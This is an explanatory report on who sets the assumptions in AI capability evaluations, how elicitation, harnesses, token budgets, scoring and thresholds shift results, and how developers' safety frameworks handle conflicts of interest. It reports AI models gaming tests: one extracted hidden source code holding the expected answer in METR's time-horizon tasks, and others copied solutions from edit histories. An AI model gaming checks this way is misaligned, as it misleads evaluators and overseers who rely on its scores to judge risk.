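# Who sets the assumptions in AI capability evaluations, and how conflicts of interest are handled

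## What is decided before an AI evaluation is run, and who has a stake in it?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as answering graduate-level chemistry questions, repairing faulty software or breaking into a computer. Other evaluations test what a system tends to do when left to itself, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers run capability evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one needs extra protection before release. Governments rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring methods, a large role in deciding which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk".

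The result of an evaluation depends on its assumptions, which are the choices people make before and during the test about the scenario, the tasks, how much effort to spend getting the model to perform at its best, the scoring, and the level at which a result starts to matter. Very often, the model's developer makes these choices and has a financial stake in the result.

Several groups have tried to list these choices. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST called for comments on draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which divides the work into three stages: setting objectives and picking benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides it more finely, down to the wording of prompts and the person or program that judges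 the answers. Following one case from start to finish makes these lists less abstract.

### One evaluation, choice by choice

Suppose a developer wants to test whether its new model can help a novice attack a company network. The developer, test and scores in this example are invented.

The team first needs a **threat scenario**, an account of who might cause harm and with what help from the model. It must decide whether the novice is a teenager who has never written a program or a computing graduate who has never attacked anything, whether the model only gives advice in a chat window or runs commands itself, and whether the target is a small firm with out-of-date software or a bank with security staff watching the network all night. The team chooses the graduate, the small firm and a model that can run commands. These choices are defensible, but so were the alternatives, some of which would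 have made the same model look far less dangerous. Before any of this, somebody decided that hacking was worth testing at all. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives priority to cyber attack and to chemical and biological misuse because the harm there could be especially large.

The next decision is which **tasks** to use. The most direct test would have real novices attack a practice network, some with the model and some without. This is called an uplift study, and it is slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one that took 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. It is much cheaper to give the model a set of hacking exercises to do alone and have software mark the answers. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies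 that test AI, warns that automation draws evaluators towards tasks that a machine can easily score. Software can easily check whether the model has found a hidden string of text, but not whether it could help someone talk a receptionist out of a password, which is where a real novice might well begin. The invented team collects 200 hidden-string exercises, so no novices take part in its test of whether the model helps them.

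Someone must also decide which **model version** to test. The version that customers use will refuse many hacking requests, so a low score may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists versions with few safeguards among the things that outside assessors may need. Even the correct version name doesn't fully identify what is being tested. The International Network notes that two hosting companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing costs.

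**Elicitation** is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, extra attempts, more computing power or further training. Much of it goes into the **harness**, the software around the model during the test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model has a chance *p* of solving an exercise in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Whether 10% or 65% is the right figure depends on the scenario, because some attackers can keep trying and others lose access after the first mistake.

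Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. This happens when a team keeps adjusting its prompts on the same exercises it will report on. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final result. The invented team explores with 5 exercises, tunes on 155 and keeps 40 back. But there is no rule for when to stop tuning, so a team that hopes for a low score can stop early because it has run out of time, without thinking it has done anything wrong.

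A score on those 40 exercises means little without a **human baseline**, the performance of people on the same work. The biology study compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, which isolates what the models added. Evaluators must also decide who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 registrants by hand for their degrees, coursework and experience with language models, and ended up with 527 usable red teams, meaning participants who play the attacker. A stricter or looser entry rule would have produced a different comparison group. The invented team takes a simpler approach, giving ten computing graduates internet access and the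 40 exercises. On average, they solve 6, or 15%.

The **scoring rule** turns what the model did into a result. Suppose the model produces the hidden string in 12 of the 40 exercises, with one attempt at each. The team then reads the logs and finds that in three of the 12, the model came across an answer file that someone had left in the test environment. It also finds that four of the exercises the model failed were broken and impossible to solve.

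| How the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Every string counts, every exercise counts | 12 of 40, or 30% |
| Leave out the broken exercises | 12 of 36, or 33% |
| Treat the answer-file cases as failures | 9 of 40, or 22.5% |
| Do both | 9 of 36, or 25% |

Leaving out broken exercises seems sensible. Whether to count a solution that the model took from an answer file is harder to decide. Using one in an exam is cheating, but a burglar who finds the key under the mat has still got into the house. Free-text answers also need a judge to score them, often another language model. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the model being tested, since models tend to score output like their own more highly.

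The **threshold** is the level of capability at which a developer or a law requires some action. Developers set theirs in a safety framework, a published policy that also states what the company will do when a model reaches that level. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, companies' own teams typically assess both the model's capabilities and the measures that reduce the risk under such frameworks. Suppose the invented framework requires new safeguards once a model scores twice the novice baseline, which is 30%. Two of the four ways of counting then trigger the safeguards and two do not, even though the model did the same thing in all four. Such differences can arise without anyone falsifying anything, though their size in real tests has to be measured.

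The last decision is **what to publish**. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosing at least the purpose of the measurement, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpreting the result, and any potential conflict of interest. Developers often disclose less. They usually report results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that these cards can give scant detail on how the company reached its results. There is good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a weapons scenario could help someone carry it out. But the invented developer could truthfully publish "the model scored 25%, below our threshold" without explaining how it reached that result.

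### Who gains from which answer

A **conflict of interest** exists when someone who shapes or judges a test stands to gain or lose from its result. The developer has the most obvious one, and can benefit from either a high or a low score.

Developers want high scores on the benchmarks they use to market their models. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as central to the marketing of new models and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single one, the ARC-AGI reasoning test. Developers have reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capability, because a high score can lead to costly safeguards or a delayed release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, because the same company is competing on capability and market position while it decides when its own system is too risky to release. They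 mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early.

The two kinds of test can measure the same skill. The ability to find flaws in software is a selling point for a security product but a warning sign in the invented evaluation, so a developer may want to allow ten attempts per exercise in the first setting and only one in the second. The incentive to get low danger scores has limits. A company that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and lose customers, many of its staff presumably care about the harm itself, and an alarming result can even advertise how powerful the model is. Which way a developer leans therefore depends on the particular test and what the developer stands to gain or lose from the result.

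Outside evaluators, like developers, have a stake. They need money and access to unreleased models, and both needs favour gentle findings. According to NPR, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small organisations, and so vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they assess.

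Campaigners against AI risk, and the philanthropists who fund research on it, have the opposite incentive. An alarming result brings attention to the cause, and probably further grants, while a finding that a model gives novices no useful help is less newsworthy. The biology study had a funder on each side: the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted both on the design, but neither had authority over it.

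Governments want to promote their own industries, and many also worry about a rival. A state that tests its own companies' models and a competitor's may welcome results that show the domestic model ahead and the foreign one unsafe. Brundage and colleagues also think competing governments are unlikely to give each other deep access, which makes a fair comparison harder. They prefer private auditors to direct government audits partly because this makes politically motivated investigations less likely.

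Finally, rival developers gain when a competitor's score falls, and they gain more if they can influence the test they all compete on. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that control of a benchmark brings power over the public narrative of AI progress. The paper involves a similar interest, because it argues that the expert labour behind good benchmarks is scarce and undervalued, and it relies partly on data from micro1, a platform for that kind of labour. The argument may be right, but knowing where the data came from helps readers assess it.

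A conflict of interest comes with a person's position, so having one doesn't imply misconduct, such as hiding or inventing a result. The hypothetical team could have reached 25% honestly, through a series of reasonable decisions that each happened to push the score in the same direction. Esposito and Zhang write a benchmark score as the model's true quality plus systematic bias plus random noise. More exercises and more attempts average out the noise but not the bias, which comes from the assumptions and recurs every time someone repeats the test. Showing that conflicts of interest actually distort results takes evidence beyond the fact that they exist.

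The conflict of interest comes from the evaluator's position, so the usual response is to have someone else run the evaluation. A **first-party evaluation** is run by the model's developer, and a **third-party evaluation** by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticized first-party evaluation, saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In favor of first-party evaluation, NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, observed that companies have better access to the relevant material and that their internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time. But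 it added that companies might be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be, and concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

The two labels describe only who carries out a test. If an outside firm runs the 40 exercises on the version of the model that the developer supplied, using the developer's scoring rule and threshold, the evaluation is third-party even though the developer set nearly every assumption in it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves, instead of checking an approach that the company has already picked.

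## How far can a result move when the assumptions change?

In the invented hacking test, four ways of counting gave scores from 22.5% to 33%. Real results can vary much more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours from the same set of runs, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

The hours are a **time horizon**, METR's measure of how difficult a task a model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A horizon of 11 hours therefore means that the model should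 succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 11 hours, and when the model succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than the person.

### Cheating

METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

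| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far outside the range the tasks can measure |

As with the answer file in the invented test, there is an argument for each row. A model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting every such run as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting the runs as successes makes some sense in a hacking scenario, but very little if the question is whether the model can do a week of research. Discarding them is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years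 of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR had a standard rule, but an evaluator that chose its rule after seeing the three numbers could have reported whichever number it preferred.

### The curve and the success bar

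METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve a little too flat and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. When METR corrected the mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

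That was an error, and METR fixed it. METR (2026) also tried other curves that it thought were about as reasonable as its own. For Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at just under 12 hours, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5. The fit can lower a model's horizon even when its record improves. When the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

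The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Leaving them out is a reasonable precaution, and for most models it changes the 50% horizon by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks that the model had done very well on. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized them, so keeping them in is also reasonable.

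METR points out that most of these alternatives fall within its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. This is a fair defence of the measure, but a weaker defence of how people quote it. In a January 2026 post for METR, a main author on the original time-horizon research wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

Changing the success bar makes a bigger difference, even with the same data and curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Opus 4.6 it is a little over one hour, against 12 hours at 50%. If a safety framework required action once a model could handle a full working day's task, Opus 4.6 would comfortably cross that threshold at 50% but fall far short at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure is unreliable, since METR doesn't report 99% horizons and says that measuring them would take many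 more very short tasks, but it illustrates how much a claim about what a model can do depends on the required success rate. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it should look at 80% or higher, while 50% or much less may be enough for someone who can discard failures and try again.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions it uses with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

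The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but this explains little of the gap. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, Astra still got 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

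OpenAI had complained about the official harness two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model kept its reasoning between actions and summarized old material instead of losing it. Without those settings, the model had to figure out the game again at every move. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use the settings that customers use. ARC Prize defends its harness by arguing that a minimal interface, the same for every company, allows a fair comparison, and that a truly general system should be able to cope with such an interface. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

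Both arguments seem right, because they are about different questions. For a test of dangerous capability, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because a competent attacker would use the best harness available. But in a hacking evaluation, the same reasoning would work against OpenAI's interest in a low score.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses leads to mistakes. OpenAI used the 99.9% in its launch announcement for Astra, and news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score.

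### The computing budget

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model may read and write during an attempt. The cap saves money, and until recently it did little harm because models that hadn't solved a task early tended to get stuck anyway.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the tasks that would distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. AISI found the same pattern on two simulated networks, where going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running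 the model.

The effect is far from universal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks unrelated to hacking.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
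| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the result for HealthBench, which barely improved with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. The averages in the table also don't show the large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

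A model that runs out of tokens does not necessarily need more of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which one model hit the token limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, yet further analysis suggested that the budget was not the main obstacle. Evaluators can check whether a larger budget would help by plotting the score against the budget and seeing whether the score is still rising at the end.

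A low token cap can be reasonable. UK AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its trend measurements because without it the newest models succeeded too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The institute acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Such a cap is fine for comparing models but a poor choice for deciding whether one of them is dangerous. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30%, the invented team's threshold, with 50 million.

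### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, and the threshold for new safeguards is 50%. With one attempt, the model is well below the threshold. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Four attempts are enough to cross the threshold, with a 59% chance of success.

How many attempts to assume depends on whether the attacker can fail without consequences and recognize a success. Cost rarely decides it. In UK AISI's tests, a run capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so ten runs cost about $100. Ten attempts, or even a thousand, are realistic for someone looking for a flaw in a program he can install on his own computer, because nobody sees the failures and a successful attack is easy to recognize. One attempt is more realistic for someone inside a company's live network, where a clumsy step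 can alert the security staff and end the attack. AISI warns that its simulated networks lack security features that real ones have, which makes them easier targets. One attempt is also the better assumption when each try takes weeks of laboratory work and a novice can't tell good instructions from bad ones.

Sometimes two different numbers from the same evaluation are both right. If an attacker tries ten similar companies once each, each company faces a 20% risk of a break-in, but the chance that at least one is broken into is 89%. A security manager could reasonably want the first number and a regulator the second.

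The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue when 20% is an average over many tasks. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each task, ten attempts at each will solve about 89% of them. If it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 20%. Real models fall between these two cases. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts can help only with the mixed third, so the share of tasks solved will probably level off at about two-thirds. With a 50% success rate, the formula would have predicted 99.9% after ten attempts. An evaluator who wants the ten-attempt figure should therefore run ten attempts on each task.

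Results also depend on whether the model receives feedback on failed attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within a run and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 points when the software indicated whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain may overstate the model's ability, because a user who receives several answers still has to pick the right one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most of the benchmarks.

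### Broken tasks

All of this assumes that the tasks work. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of the best-known tests of software repair and found that a sizable share of their tasks were faulty.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a description of a real software problem, and hidden tests then check its repair. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each one, and used tasks of this kind in its safety framework (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The company later had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The most common flaw was that the hidden tests required details nobody had asked for. One required a function with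 a particular name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had reached 80.9%. But some models could pass them because answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Flawed tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, but nobody can say how large either effect was.

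OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was roughly 30%. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

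The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

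OpenAI competes on both of these tests, so it matters how it chose what to audit. For SWE-bench Verified, it started from problems that its own model failed, a method that works well for finding tests that wrongly reject an answer but is likely to miss tests that wrongly accept one. The second audit screened the whole public set and found both kinds. In OpenAI's favour, it withdrew its own advice and published evidence that its own model had seen answers in advance. There is also some outside support, since Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

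Readers of a published score can seldom tell which of these choices were made in producing it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the token limit or prompt wording. When more than one organization had reported the same measurement, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such comparisons were rare because only one party had reported any result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

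## Who makes these choices today?

When a developer tests whether its own model is dangerous, it makes nearly all the choices. It describes the threat, sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. The table shows who decides what in tests under a developer's safety framework. The third column mostly follows OpenAI's rules, which clearly specify who makes the final decision.

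| Choice | Who usually decides | Who can overrule | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The developer's safety staff; at OpenAI an internal advisory group approves it | The chief executive, then the board | A summary in the safety framework |
| Tasks | The developer, which may also borrow or commission a benchmark | The chief executive, then the board | Most of a public benchmark, little of a private one |
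| Model version and elicitation | The developer | The chief executive, then the board | Whatever the system card reports |
| Scoring rule | The developer, or the maker of the benchmark | The chief executive, then the board, for internal tests | The rule for most public benchmarks, seldom the logs |
| Threshold | The developer | The board | The full wording |
| Whether the model has crossed it | The chief executive, on the advisory group's recommendation | The board | The verdict and selected evidence |
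| Whether to call in outsiders | The developer | The board; at Anthropic, a separate trust can request a review of risk reports | Whatever the developer and the outsiders publish |
| What to publish | The developer | The board | The published version, sometimes with passages removed |

### How OpenAI sets and applies its thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

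The wording of a threshold contains assumptions. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is a cautious choice, because the same model would look less helpful compared with the tools of 2026, which include rival chatbots.

Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads the results and can ask for deeper study. The verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide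 without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Changes to the framework, which OpenAI calls a "living document", go through the same process. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, so models can no longer cross a threshold in either area. OpenAI gave reasons for both changes, arguing, for example, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

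OpenAI can also relax the safeguards that a threshold triggers if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protection. It writes that "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but promises to do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, to announce it publicly, and to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI would judge the risk itself, though the announcement would give outsiders something to check. OpenAI has outsiders test capabilities only "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" and such testing is available and feasible.

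New laws have not replaced this arrangement. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices fit California and European Union rules, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model the company had put at that level.

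A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built its own version of the test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs code from web pages in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

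A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI had to decide whether the evidence was enough. It chose the answer that required more of the company, which is evidence against the suspicion that a developer will always argue its model falls below the threshold. The precautions also had drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

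Despite the designation, OpenAI released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also written that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". That update was still in progress in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

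In the meantime, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It then judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in a set of tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement gave no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether 80% would have delayed the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already criticized the sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

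### Anthropic changes what follows from a threshold

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, tied capability thresholds to defined sets of safeguards. Once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the stronger set in place. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

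Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It now publishes "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set goals for its safety work, and "Risk Reports", which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it would "remain free to take measures such as pausing" even when the policy didn't require them.

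In its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though it worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic may now decide case by case how to respond to an evaluation that would have triggered a fixed response under the old policy.

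Anthropic updated the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.0 had set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning and said the substance had not significantly changed. But the second is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat scenario.

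Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave some power to people outside management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, can now request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also lists all eight versions of the policy on its website, with changes marked in four, which helps outsiders track the changes.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts, and this omission would tend to make a model look less capable. In another area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic concluded that all of this posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three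 months to six to avoid rushed work. It deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders would have struggled to discover most of it. But Anthropic also judged the seriousness of its own shortfalls and set its own new deadline.

### Developers choose the measure as well

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Carro and colleagues' warning about judges from the same model family applies here, although a generous rating would make Claude look more powerful and therefore more worrying. An outsider would need records of Anthropic's internal work to check the index.

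Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for capability thresholds shared across the industry. It called **perplexity**, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* tokens in the text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

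The formula is less objective than it looks, because the result depends on which text the tester uses and how the model divides it into tokens. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's published values come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because a better harness or a larger computing budget can greatly increase what a model can do without changing its perplexity. OpenAI says that other evaluations should accompany the measure, and it published its own values even though they are commercially sensitive.

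### Who owned FrontierMath?

A developer may have paid for a benchmark that appears more independent because it comes from an outside organisation. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models solved less than 2% of them, according to Epoch AI, and that OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% when the company unveiled it that December. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until the day of the unveiling.

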